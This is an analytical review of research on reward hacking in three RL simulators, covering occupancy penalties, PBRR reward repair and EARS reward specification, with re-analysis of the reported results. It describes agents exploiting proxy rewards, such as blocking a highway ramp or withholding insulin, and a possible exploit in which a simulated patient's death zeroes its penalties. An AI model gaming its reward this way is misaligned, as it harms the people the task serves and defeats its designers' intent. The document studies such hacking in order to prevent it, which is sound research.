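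The last two versions appear to report KL results from the same runs on the three simulators. The medians match, and the standard deviations in the later version are larger by a constant 12%, as they would be if the divisor changed from five to four. The later version therefore adds new penalties but doesn't replicate the KL findings.

The preprint also tested the reversed penalty, which gives the agent a bonus for being different from the policy that had hacked each proxy.

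| What the bonus compares | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | −58.23 | −8.35 | −10.4 |
| States | −1.10 | −14.28 | −186.1 |
| State-action pairs | −1.07 | −14.23 | −93.1 |
| Hacking policy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

On traffic, the occupancy bonus did better than any penalty in the main experiment, and its state-action version closed 90% of the gap. There is essentially one way to hack this proxy, which is to park on the ramp, and a policy that avoids doing so can do little except merge. On pandemic and glucose, the bonus's policies score below the base policy, so they would still count as hacking under the later definition, although the preprint says the bonus consistently avoids reward hacking.

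The bonus is also fragile, because it pushes the agent away from some behavior without directing it toward any other. On traffic, a state-action coefficient of 0.005 gave a median of −1.08, but doubling the coefficient gave −205, more than three times as bad as the original hack.

The action bonus scored −10.4 on glucose, oddly much better than the −43.4 that agents reached by training on the true reward itself. The preprint highlights this as the best glucose score, but it may be the worst result. The hacking policy gives little insulin, so one sure way to act differently is to give a great deal, which can kill the patient. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who built on the same code, note that if the simulated patient dies, all rewards are zero for the rest of the run. Because health risk counts as negative reward, a patient who died early would score as if in excellent health.

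Neither paper reports that this happened. But the median stays between −10.3 and −10.6 while the coefficient varies a thousandfold, which looks more like one extreme behaviour than careful dosing. If patients were dying, the glucose task's true reward could itself be hacked, and agents that start from a sensible controller may never have found the exploit. Anyone reusing the task should report survival alongside the score.

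### The same penalties with weaker base policies

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later retuned the occupancy penalties as a baseline for PBRR, their method for learning a correction to the proxy. To make the baseline as strong as possible, they too chose the penalty that gave the highest true reward, averaged over three seeds.

For traffic and glucose, where their base policies were weaker, they searched over both divergences (KL and chi-squared), both kinds of occupancy (state-only and state-action) and seven coefficients, which made 28 combinations for each simulator. They left out action penalties. They tested chi-squared with the same seven coefficients as in the original sweeps, and state-action KL beat it on both simulators. For the pandemic, they kept the original base policy and did not run a search. They used state-only KL with a coefficient of 0.06, which they described as the best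 setting in the earlier paper. In that paper's sweep, 0.12 scored higher (−10.24 compared with −10.71), although the difference is within the noise.

The baseline therefore used KL on all three simulators, but only two of those choices tested KL against chi-squared. Even the traffic comparison wasn't quite even:

| | Best KL coefficient, original base policy | KL coefficient chosen, weaker base policy | Largest KL coefficient in the new search | Largest chi-squared coefficient in the new search |
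|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.0001 | 0.005 (50 times larger) | 0.005 | 5 times its original best |
| Glucose | 0.015 | 0.06 (4 times larger) | 0.15 | 5 times its original best |

On traffic, the selected KL penalty was the strongest one in the search, so an even stronger one might have done better. The chi-squared options only went up to five times the original best, so if the new setting needed a penalty fifty times stronger, the search could have found it for KL but not for chi-squared.

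A KL coefficient tuned for one base policy can be a poor choice for another, even when the simulator and both rewards stay the same. With the original base policies, the two newly chosen KL settings had scored −2.08 on traffic, close to no improvement, and −78.3 on glucose, below the base policy.

Weaker base policies coincided with stronger penalties, which is surprising because an agent has more to gain by moving away from a weaker base policy. Shorter training complicates the comparison. To save time, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cut training on glucose from 500 rounds of 100,000 steps to 150 rounds of 10,000, about 3% of the original amount. They checked that agents still hacked the proxy under the new settings, but the best coefficient may depend on training length as well as the base policy.

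They conclude that the base policies in their experiments were not good enough for any of these penalties to succeed. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to a base policy that performs poorly, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues had avoided this problem by starting from reasonably good base policies, so their results of 84% on traffic and 86% on glucose depend on a good base policy.

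## Correcting or rewriting the reward itself

A penalty leaves the proxy as wrong as it was and only limits how far the agent can follow it. For a penalty to work, the policy the designer wants must score better on the penalized objective than both the base policy and the hack. Some made-up numbers show how a weak base policy can make this impossible:

| | Good base policy | Weak base policy |
|---|---|---|
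| Wanted policy | Proxy gain 2, distance 1 | Proxy gain 3, distance 4 |
| Hack | Proxy gain 3.5, distance 5 | Proxy gain 4.5, distance 5 |

With the good base policy, the wanted policy ranks first for any penalty coefficient between 0.375 and 2. With the weak base policy, the wanted policy beats the base policy only if the coefficient is below 0.75, and beats the hack only if it is above 1.5, so no coefficient works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make this argument in words and conclude that a designer without a good base policy has to change the proxy itself.

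A correction to the reward could supply something the proxy leaves out, such as political cost on the pandemic simulator. No penalty can do that, so even a good base policy may not be enough.

### How PBRR repairs a proxy

PBRR (Preference-Based Reward Repair) keeps the proxy R̃ and adds a learned correction g:

R̂(s, a, s′) = R̃(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Every possible true reward equals the proxy plus some correction, so this form rules nothing out. The hope is that the correction is simpler than the whole reward and therefore takes fewer human judgements to learn. Each round has five steps:

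1. Train a policy with PPO on the current reward, which in the first round is just the proxy.
2. Run this policy k times and the base policy k times.
3. Pair every run of one with every run of the other, and ask a person which run in each pair is better. This gives k² comparisons.
4. Fit a new correction network to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. Add the correction to the original proxy and start again.

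The fitting in step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers run A to run B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(R̂(A) − R̂(B)) )

Here R̂(A) is the discounted total reward of run A. The usual way to learn a reward from comparisons is to make the observed winners as probable as possible. PBRR adds two terms to that loss:

L(g) = − Σ log P(winner beats loser)
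+ λ₁ · average over agreed pairs of [ g(winner)² + g(loser)² ]
+ λ₂ · average over disputed pairs of g(winner)²

A pair of runs is agreed if the original proxy ranks the two runs in the same order as the person, and disputed otherwise. The λ₁ term keeps the correction close to zero on both runs in agreed pairs, and the λ₂ term keeps it close to zero on the run the person preferred in each disputed pair.

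In a disputed pair, the model can put the winner ahead by raising its reward or lowering the loser's, but only raising the winner's carries a penalty. If p is the predicted probability that the winner wins, setting the derivative with respect to g(winner) to zero gives g(winner) = (1 − p) / (2λ₂). Lowering the loser's reward pushes p towards 1 without a penalty, so g(winner) shrinks towards zero and nearly the whole correction falls on the loser.

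For example, suppose that on the highway merge the base policy merges clumsily, with an average speed of 25, and the hacking policy parks a car on the ramp, with an average speed of 28.5. A well-timed merge would give 27, but neither policy produces one. People prefer the clumsy merge to the parked car, so the repaired reward must score the clumsy merge higher, say by 2.

| Behaviour | Proxy | After raising the winner | After lowering the loser |
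|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy merge | 25 | 30.5 | 25 |
| Parked car | 28.5 | 28.5 | 23 |
| Well-timed merge | 27 | 27 | 27 |

Both repaired rewards fit the comparison, but an agent trained on the first would copy the base policy's clumsy merge, while an agent trained on the second would find the well-timed one.

A comparison doesn't show which moment made the losing run worse. The base policy's runs help because they also contain ordinary driving. The λ₂ term keeps the correction near zero for behavior in the winning runs, so the network mostly lowers the reward for behavior that appears only in losing runs, such as a car standing on the ramp.

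This design suits a proxy that sets rewards too high, as the pandemic proxy does, because leaving out a penalty can only raise a reward. It does not fit the glucose proxy, which penalizes insulin that the patient needs. To allow for proxies like this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both λs to 10 divided by the number of agreed pairs, so the two extra terms shrink as that number grows.

PBRR learns mostly from comparisons that the trained policy loses to the base policy, so it can stop improving once the trained policy wins them. The paper gives a one-step example with four options. The agent first picks the option that the proxy overrates. This option loses to the base policy's choice, so PBRR lowers its reward. The agent's next pick beats the base policy's choice. The proxy already ranked those two correctly, so PBRR makes no further correction, even though the proxy underrates a better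 option.

### Testing it on the simulators

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the three simulators and on their harder version of the tomato-watering gridworld. No people took part. A program drew each preference from the Bradley-Terry formula, using the true reward. All methods trained their policies with PPO, and the baselines differed in which reward they learned and which runs they compared:

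| Method | Reward | Runs compared | Occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty | Proxy, unchanged | None | Yes |
| Learning from scratch | New network | Most uncertain pairs, from the current and base policies | No |
| Learning from scratch with a penalty | New network | Current policy against base policy | Yes |
| Residual reward modelling | Proxy plus correction, usual loss | Most uncertain pairs, from the current policy | No |
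| Residual reward modelling with a penalty | Proxy plus correction, usual loss | Current policy against base policy | Yes |
| PBRR | Proxy plus correction, three-term loss | Current policy against base policy | No |

Learning from scratch follows a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. Residual reward modelling comes from Chenyang Cao and colleagues, who used it in 2025 to teach robots to handle objects. Both methods train several networks at once and choose the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most.

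The main results are averages over three seeds, on a scale where the base policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. This table shows how PBRR stood after two rounds:

| Environment | Comparisons per round | Comparisons after two rounds | PBRR against the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 361 | 722 | Ahead of all |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 | Level with learning from scratch |
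| Glucose | 1,521 | 3,042 | Ahead of all |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | 12,482 | Ahead of all |

By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every preference-learning baseline in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the base policy in each. It also beat the tuned penalty, but the comparison is uneven because the true reward was used to choose one setting for the penalty, while it was used to generate hundreds or thousands of preferences for PBRR.

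PBRR's performance was also steadier in the traffic, pandemic and gridworld environments. Some baselines eventually matched it, but their performance rose and fell as they collected more preferences, so a designer would have to guess which round to keep.

The gridworld shows how the baselines go wrong. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch favoured entering any square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one tomato instead of watering them all. Residual reward modelling compared only runs that headed for the sprinkler. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way won those comparisons, which raised the reward for those few squares, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. PBRR with the usual loss overvalued the three tomatoes that the base policy waters.

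Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran PBRR and the four preference-learning baselines with six more seeds. In each round, they dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results and averaged the other five. PBRR significantly outperformed every baseline in at least one round in every environment except traffic, and no baseline significantly outperformed it after the comparisons began. Leading in at least one of several rounds is a lenient test, and dropping the two worst runs can hide occasional failures. The extra seeds also covered fewer rounds than the main experiment on the three simulators. They did not rerun the tuned penalty, so the evidence for PBRR's lead over it comes from three seeds.

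The paper's statement that PBRR never uses privileged information is true of the training but not of all the settings. The experimenters chose the correction network's size and learning rate, among other settings, using comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward. They did the same for the networks that learn from scratch, so this shouldn't favour PBRR over those baselines, but a designer working outside a simulator could not make such comparisons.

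### Traffic, and which parts matter

The traffic simulator provides the weakest evidence for repairing a proxy reward. Learning a reward from scratch matched PBRR after two rounds, or after one with an added bonus for exploring uncertain states. Residual reward modelling also caught up when it used PBRR's loss. This may be because a car parked on a ramp is so much worse than ordinary driving that almost any set of comparisons will reveal the problem, so choosing the runs carefully adds little.

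Removing both extra terms from the loss made training less stable and lowered the true reward in all four environments. Removing either one alone did no harm on traffic or the gridworld, so the parked car illustrates the λ₂ term but doesn't show that traffic needs it. The λ₁ term mattered more on the pandemic simulator, and the λ₂ term mattered more on glucose. The glucose result is surprising because the λ₂ term assumes that the proxy reward is too high, and the glucose proxy isn't.

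Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced the proxies to test this assumption more directly. In the gridworld, they gave three of the nine tomatoes a negative reward, and PBRR still came close to the best policy but needed more comparisons. On traffic, they used the true reward without its speed term as the proxy, and PBRR repaired it in a single round. On the pandemic, they made the penalty for critical cases 20 times smaller, and PBRR was again faster than learning from scratch. They call all three proxies pessimistic, but by their own definition the pandemic one is optimistic, since shrinking a penalty raises the reward. The pandemic proxy is still useful because the suite otherwise lacks misweighted proxies.

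PBRR does not work well if the initial proxy is too poor. When it started from a randomly initialized network instead of a human-written proxy, it did not come close to the best policy in the gridworld. The PBRR paper recommends learning from scratch in that case.

In another test, half of each batch compared two runs of the trained policy with each other. This slowed early progress on the pandemic and the gridworld and led to a later decline on glucose, but it eventually did better than standard PBRR on the pandemic. This fits the four-option example, in which comparing the trained policy with the base policy corrects less of the reward once the trained policy is better.

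### A random base policy, noisy answers and longer training

PBRR's results barely changed when a randomly initialized network replaced the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the base policy's quality matters less than how well its runs cover the states and actions that the trained policy visits, and that a random policy should therefore be good enough for many tasks. The base policy probably also has to do better than the hacking policy, because otherwise the comparisons would confirm the proxy's mistake. A random policy can do so on these simulators if hacking is disastrous enough, but it might not when a hack is only slightly worse than competent behaviour.

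The noise test covers only the gridworld. It divides the difference in true reward between two runs by a temperature T, so a higher T makes the simulated person's answers more random. A pair they would judge correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 is judged correctly only 75% of the time at T = 2. PBRR still worked at T = 1.1 but did worse at T = 2.

The same formula produces very different amounts of noise on the three simulators. True rewards on traffic and glucose run into the thousands, and with gaps that large the formula almost never picks the worse run. Pandemic scores mostly lie between −3 and −30, and when two runs differ by 1, the formula picks the better one only 73% of the time. The traffic and glucose results therefore provide little evidence of how PBRR would handle people who make mistakes.

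In the glucose comparisons, the experimenters saved memory by cutting each 20-day run into three segments of 1,920 steps, a little under seven days each. They labelled the segments using a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, which puts about 94% of the weight on each segment's first day. A policy that harms the patient slowly could do most of the damage after that day, when it would hardly affect the label.

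A repaired reward is still a proxy, and enough optimization can exploit it, as happened on glucose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different seeds, and these policies did nearly as well as possible on all three simulators. Longer training then improved the pandemic policies and did no harm on traffic, but on glucose the true reward eventually fell.

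They suggest training the final policy for only as many steps as the repair used. This is a severe restriction for glucose, where the repair used only about 3% of the original training. A designer who later wants a better policy cannot simply train for longer.

### What the proofs cover

The paper proves two kinds of result about PBRR, and neither applies directly to these experiments.

PBRR has a proven bound on cumulative regret, the total amount by which the policies it runs fall short of the best policy over T rounds. The bound grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that a run's true reward is a weighted sum of its features. It also requires an extra exploration step, in which the algorithm compares a different pair of possibly optimal policies if that pair would be much more informative than the trained policy and the base policy.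 Finding such a pair is intractable on the simulators, so the tested version always compares the trained policy with the base policy, and the bound doesn't cover it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the version with extra exploration, but only on three tiny random environments with six states, three actions and runs of four steps. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T, as predicted. To get this result, they had to make one of the theorem's constants much smaller than the proof requires, because otherwise the algorithm would not have ruled out any policies.

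The other result does concern the version without extra exploration. If the best policy for the repaired reward stays the same from one round to the next, its true reward is at least as high as the base policy's, so that policy can't be hacking under the correlation-based definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. The proof assumes that people compare every run the two policies could produce, never make mistakes, and judge runs by regret. It also assumes that the correction fits every answer and that the two extra loss terms fade away.

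The regret of a run is a different quantity from cumulative regret. It adds up how much worse each action was than the best action available at that moment:

regret(run) = Σₜ γᵗ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V* is the best return achievable from a state, and Q* is the best return achievable after taking a given action there. Suppose one patient starts very ill and gets perfect treatment, while another starts healthy and gets careless treatment. The first run has zero regret, even though its total reward may be lower.

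In the experiments, the simulated answers were based on total reward, with added noise, because regret takes too much computation on these simulators. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would guarantee only that PBRR matches the base policy. That guarantee means almost nothing when the base policy is random, so PBRR's success in that test needs another explanation.

### Writing a reward without running the simulator

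PBRR has to train and run a new policy in every round, which is slow in a simulator and can be dangerous outside one. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) propose Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which needs no runs and discards the proxy instead of repairing it.

The first step in EARS is to choose what the reward should measure. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3 language model hold a scripted conversation, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They list possible objectives, drop those that can't be measured from the agent's observations, and write a short Python function to compute each of the rest. In the pandemic simulator, these features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of restrictions. The model also guesses the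 range of each feature's total over a whole run.

In the next stage, EARS learns how much weight to give each feature. It draws random totals from the guessed ranges, and each set of totals represents an imagined run. It then collects a preference between two of these runs, such as one with few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and one with more cases under looser rules. The two runs differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

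EARS chooses the pairs that should teach it the most. If it assumes that answers contain no mistakes, it looks at all the weights w that fit the answers so far. For two imagined runs with feature totals Φ₁ and Φ₂, it finds the smallest and largest values of

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

If these are −3 and 5, some of the remaining weights favour one run and some favour the other, so the pair gets a score of 8. If they are 1 and 10,000, all the remaining weights favour the same run, so the pair scores zero. When answers are noisy, EARS trains ten small networks and picks the pairs on which their predictions vary most.

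### Two true rewards on each simulator

The 2026 paper gives each simulator two true rewards and tests how well a method recovers each of them:

| Simulator | Goal | What the reward contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | With political cost | Critical cases, strictness, changes in restrictions, political cost |
| Pandemic | Without political cost | The same, minus political cost |
| Glucose | Health | Risk from high or low glucose, plus a charge for insulin |
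| Glucose | Cost | Price of insulin, plus expected emergency visits for low glucose |
| Traffic | Target speed | Speeds near a target, safe gaps, gentle acceleration |
| Traffic | Average speed | Average speed of all cars |

The goals that omit political cost, target cost or target average speed closely resemble the suite's proxies. They still make sense as true rewards here, because the experiment tests whether a method can recover whatever goal its user has, even an unusual one.

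The formulas also reveal how strong the political cost is. It applies when the government tightens restrictions while ρ, the share of people infected, critical or dead, is below 0.5%:

political cost = 10 · ( (0.005 − ρ) / 0.005 )²

Tightening restrictions while nobody is infected therefore incurs a penalty of 10, the same as a day on which the entire population is in critical condition. Few people who care about political cost would weigh the two equally.

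The target-speed goal for traffic differs from commute time, which other papers give as the suite's true reward. It measures how far each car is from the target speed and squares the differences, which heavily penalizes a single stopped car. If the target is 30 and twenty cars slow to 25 for a merge, the speed term is 0.83. If one car parks and nineteen drive at 30, it is 0.78, so merging scores higher. With more than 36 cars, parking would again score higher. The PBRR paper is unclear about what the true reward is, because it describes it as commute time but removes a speed term from it in one test.

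The glucose formulas subtract 10 trillion from the reward if the patient dies, which closes the loophole left by giving zero reward after death. Anyone reusing the simulator would benefit from adopting this penalty.

### How well comparisons and descriptions worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used Kendall's tau to score how well each learned reward ranked 500 simulator runs. Tau is 1 if the learned and true rewards put all the runs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.73 means that about 86% of pairs of runs are in the right order.

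With 2,000 noisy comparisons based on the true reward, EARS scored 0.73 on the pandemic simulator with political cost and 0.94 without it. It scored 0.74 on glucose for health and 0.71 for cost, and 0.90 on traffic for average speed. When EARS used the raw observations instead of the designed features, its glucose scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

In other versions tested in the paper, people supply a written description instead of answering comparisons. Gemini reads the description and answers the comparisons itself, by majority vote over three attempts. In the baseline, Gemini receives the same description and writes the reward function directly.

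There were two levels of detail. The realistic description covers what a careful person might say about goals, outcomes to avoid and trade-offs. The privileged one comes from a language model that saw the true reward's code, and it includes exact exchange rates between terms. These are the scores for four of the six goals, averaged over three seeds:

| Goal | Realistic: direct prompting | Realistic: EARS | Privileged: direct prompting | Privileged: EARS |
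|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS had a large advantage only on glucose health, where direct prompting did poorly and varied a lot between seeds. On the other three goals, direct prompting already worked fairly well.

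The two remaining goals were harder. For target speed on traffic, direct prompting scored 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.17 with the privileged one. EARS scored lower than direct prompting with the realistic description and only 0.20 with the privileged one. For the pandemic with political cost, EARS scored 0.32 with the privileged description, less than half its score with comparisons based on the true reward.

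A description might fail in the pandemic simulator because the relative weights in the reward formula are hard to infer or apply. The realistic description gives preventing critical illness as the primary goal and advises great reluctance to tighten restrictions when infections are low. Nobody could infer from this that one early tightening counts as much as a day with everyone critically ill. The privileged description does include this relative weight, but the model may not have applied it consistently.

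Direct prompting did better on the three goals that resemble the suite's proxies than on the other three. This is roughly what one would expect if proxies are the rewards people find easy to write down. Describing the goal in more detail didn't reliably help. In three of the five direct-prompting comparisons given here, the more detailed "privileged" description scored lower than the less detailed one.

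### What these scores leave out

The experimenters did not train a policy on any of the rewards that EARS produced, arguing that ranking measures the reward directly and that training on these simulators takes a lot of compute. But reward hacking appears when an agent optimizes a reward, and a reward can rank ordinary runs well while badly overrating one strange behaviour. The 500 runs came from policies being trained on the true reward, so hacks were probably rare among them. Scoring the suite's own proxies on the same runs would be a helpful check. If they scored highly, the measure would clearly be missing the kind of error the suite was built to expose.

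The scores based on true-reward comparisons have another problem, because the answers to those comparisons contained information about the test. The true reward can score only real steps in the simulator, not imagined totals. To compare imagined runs, the experimenters therefore used a substitute fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 runs that they later used for evaluation. The results based on written descriptions don't have this problem, because Gemini supplied those answers.

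EARS also matched or beat two methods that learned from comparisons between real runs. One of these had a difficult task because it fed every step of a run into a small network, about 60,000 inputs for a pandemic run, without putting the numbers on a common scale. The other method, which added up the observations over each run, came closer to EARS.

### What people would have to provide

These approaches put the human effort in different places:

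| Approach | What people provide | What has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy penalty | A good base policy and a suitable coefficient | The policy during training |
| PBRR | A rough proxy, a base policy for contrast, and hundreds or thousands of comparisons | A new policy in every round |
| EARS with comparisons | 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons of imagined runs | Nothing |
| EARS with a description | About a page of text | Nothing |

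A good base policy is easy to get if one already exists, as with human driving, but may be impossible to get for a new task. PBRR replaces that requirement with many human comparisons between runs. At one minute per comparison, a round would take 6 hours on traffic and 104 hours on the pandemic. The pandemic round might take less time, because its 6,241 comparisons involve only 158 runs, and ranking those runs would settle every comparison. But each run covers more than six months of an epidemic, so even one is hard to judge.

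People might also not judge runs the way the formulas assume. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, describe recent doubts that people judge runs by total reward, and consider regret as an alternative. A wrong assumption can lead to a poor reward even if everyone answers honestly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead study whether people can learn to answer the way an algorithm expects.

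Comparisons also don't record why a person preferred one run to another. In the gridworld, the preferred run was always the one that visited more tomatoes, and learning from scratch produced a reward for standing on a tomato. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* treats this as a general weakness of yes-or-no answers, because a network can learn to reward features that merely accompany the preferred runs. It proposes collecting a short written reason with each preference. A person comparing the tomato runs could then write that the agent should be rewarded for watering tomatoes rather than for standing on them.

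EARS avoids long recordings, but its imagined runs can be physically impossible, such as an epidemic with almost no infections but a large share of the population in critical condition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a study with domain experts to find out whether people can reason sensibly about such cases.

In its first round, PBRR trains a policy on the unrepaired proxy and runs it to show people what goes wrong, a burden that a count of preferences doesn't include. In a simulator, the resulting blocked ramp or untreated patient harms no one. Without a good simulator, the hack would have to be allowed to happen on a real road or to a real patient.

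## What three simulators can and cannot settle

The three simulators let researchers test a remedy against exploits that are known to occur, and their shared code lets others check the result.

### What shared code made possible

Laidlaw and colleagues published their code and trained base policies. Liu and colleagues started from those policies, so two groups have now trained with the same occupancy penalty on the same simulators from the same starting point. This table compares their results for the chi-squared version of the penalty at matching coefficients, with each paper's score for the base policy in brackets.

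| Task | Coefficient | Laidlaw and colleagues | Rerun by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.08 | −12.20 (−12.26) | −12.22 (−12.01) |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.05 | −113.3 (−72.6) | −90.2 (−79.7) |
| Traffic | 0.0002 | −1,850 (−2,280) | −1,064 (−1,004) |
| Tomato gridworld | 0.05 | 7.99 (5.86) | 0.46 (5.96) |

In both papers, this coefficient changes little on the pandemic simulator and worsens results on glucose. On traffic, the policy beats the base policy in one paper and does slightly worse in the other. The gridworld results contradict each other, and Liu and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Their main gridworld result for the same penalty is 9.10, so the method can work in their setup.

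Rerunning a rival's method can also reveal weaknesses its inventors missed. ORPO's discriminator, for example, was undertrained. After more discriminator training, the traffic policy spent 0.018% of its time in state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, down from 0.038%.

### Three tasks are a small sample

If two mitigations are equally good, each has an even chance of scoring higher on any one simulator. The chance that a given one scores higher on all three is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. With five simulators, the chance would be one in 32.

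Occupancy penalties also had more chances to come first, because Laidlaw and colleagues tested four kinds of occupancy penalty and two kinds of action penalty. If all six were equally good, an occupancy penalty would come first on all three simulators with probability (4/6)³, or about 30%.

Counting wins ignores their size. State-action chi-squared achieved a larger share of the possible improvement than the action KL penalty did, by 14 percentage points on traffic, 10 on the pandemic and 89 on glucose. The average lead is 38 points, but the usual 95% confidence interval for three such numbers runs from −73 to +148. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the simulators as a random sample of tasks, when researchers picked them by hand. The lead on glucose is much larger than the differences between seeds, but it is uncertain how many other tasks resemble glucose.

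More seeds cannot answer that. If a remedy's lead varies between tasks with standard deviation T and between seeds with standard deviation S, then the average lead over k tasks with n seeds each has a standard error of

√( T²/k + S²/(kn) )

If T is 44, roughly the spread of the three leads above, and S is 20, the standard error with three tasks and five seeds per task is 25.9. Raising the number of seeds to 100 per task lowers it only to 25.4, while testing 12 tasks with five seeds each lowers it to 13.0.

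Removing one simulator shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks. The numbers below are each penalty's average share of the possible improvement, calculated from the best scores that Laidlaw and colleagues report. (State-only KL on traffic counts at its best median, −1.34, despite a failed run.)

| Penalty | All three | Without glucose | Without traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, state-action pairs | 60% | 48% | 49% |
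| KL, state-action pairs | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| KL, states | 46% | 45% | 35% |
| Chi-squared, states | 29% | 12% | 40% |
| KL, actions | 23% | 35% | −1% |
| Chi-squared, actions | 22% | 37% | −4% |

State-action chi-squared ranks first in every column, which is the best evidence for it in the suite. The rest of the order is less stable. State-only chi-squared drops to last place, behind both action penalties, when glucose is left out, and moves ahead of state-only KL when traffic is left out.

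Advice drawn from some environments can mislead in others. Max-min training, the method proposed by Liu and colleagues, trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation r with the proxy. From results on traffic and the gridworld, they conclude that values of about 0.3 to 0.4 give the most robust policies, and they suggest starting with a moderate value when r is unknown. But in their appendix, training with r at 0.3 produced policies worse than the base policy on the other two simulators. The true reward was −19.27 on the pandemic simulator, against −12.01 for the base policy, and −118.3 on glucose, against −79.7.

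Researchers have found the same problem outside work on reward hacking. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana et al., NeurIPS 2022) compared learning methods on whole families of related tasks, including traffic-signal control at junctions with different layouts and traffic volumes. Testing on a whole family often ranked the methods substantially differently from testing on a few selected cases.

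Each of the three simulators could also become a family of environments with different settings. To study when hacking appears, Pan and colleagues already varied the amount of random testing in the pandemic and the precision of the cars' accelerations, and their bottleneck road had between one and four controlled cars among 10 to 20 human drivers. A comparison of mitigations could use the same settings to check whether the same one always works best.

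The simulators also differ in what they can test. Liu and colleagues report that the pandemic base policy has a return of −12.01 under both the proxy and the true reward. The two rewards differ only in political cost, which can never raise the reward, so this policy must almost never incur it. If those figures are right, the two rewards are nearly identical under this policy and their correlation is close to 1, far above the 0.7 that Liu and colleagues assume. This makes the 0.98 implied by the best chi-squared coefficient less surprising for this simulator.

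The pandemic hack depends on tightening restrictions when very few people are infected, which the base policy hardly ever does. The simulator can test whether a remedy keeps an agent close to familiar behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how strong a penalty should be for a given correlation.

### The missing harmless pairs

The later suite left out the four reward pairs from 2022 that larger networks did not exploit. Keeping only exploitable pairs makes sense for testing whether a remedy works, but it doesn't show how much the remedy hurts performance when the proxy was already good enough. Even a remedy that always returned the base policy would beat unrestrained training on all three simulators.

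The cost could matter, since a designer doesn't know in advance whether a proxy is exploitable. Suppose a penalty achieves a share S of the possible improvement whether or not the proxy is sound. Training without a penalty achieves 100% if the proxy is sound and a much lower share H if the agent hacks it. The penalty is then worth using, on average, if the fraction of exploitable proxies is above

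(100% − S) / (100% − H)

| Simulator | S, best penalty | H, hacked policy | Fraction of exploitable proxies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 84% | −4,081% | 0.4% |
| Pandemic | 21% | −180% | 28% |
| Glucose | 86% | −1,803% | 0.7% |

Hacking on the traffic and glucose simulators is so damaging that a penalty would be worth using even if fewer than one proxy in a hundred were exploitable. On the pandemic simulator, whether a penalty is worth using depends on how common exploitable proxies are. Five of the nine pairs from 2022 were exploitable, but Pan and colleagues designed them to study hacking, so the fraction among ordinary proxies may be quite different.

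The assumption behind this table is probably too harsh on penalties, especially for the pandemic, where much of the shortfall comes from the missing political cost. Training policies on the true reward with the penalty switched on would replace the assumption with a measurement of how much improvement the penalty prevents. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the true reward without a penalty, but they do not report a run with one.

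Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came close to testing a harmless pair. One of their additional pandemic proxies has a much smaller penalty for critical cases, which resembles the pandemic pair that proved harmless in 2022. But they used it to measure how quickly PBRR repairs a reward, and didn't measure the drawbacks of repairing one that was already good enough.

### Scores that cannot be compared

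The three later papers use the same simulators but differ in nearly everything that determines a score:

| | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Reasonably good imitations | The same saved networks | Weaker imitations for traffic and glucose |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 3 in the main results |
| Use of the true reward | Chooses the penalty coefficient | Evaluation only, for max-min training | Generates the preferences and chooses the penalty used as a baseline |
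| Headline measure | Median true reward | Worst-case return | Mean true reward, rescaled and clipped |
| Base policy's score on traffic | −2,280 | −1,004 | 0 by definition |

The first two papers should be scoring the same network, so the gap between their scores in the last row is odd, and neither paper explains it. Whatever the cause, traffic scores can't be compared across the two papers. Max-min training scored −750 on traffic, closer to zero than the −930 that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training directly on the true reward. Relative to the base policy's score in the same paper, however, −750 is only 25% closer to zero, while −930 is 59% closer.

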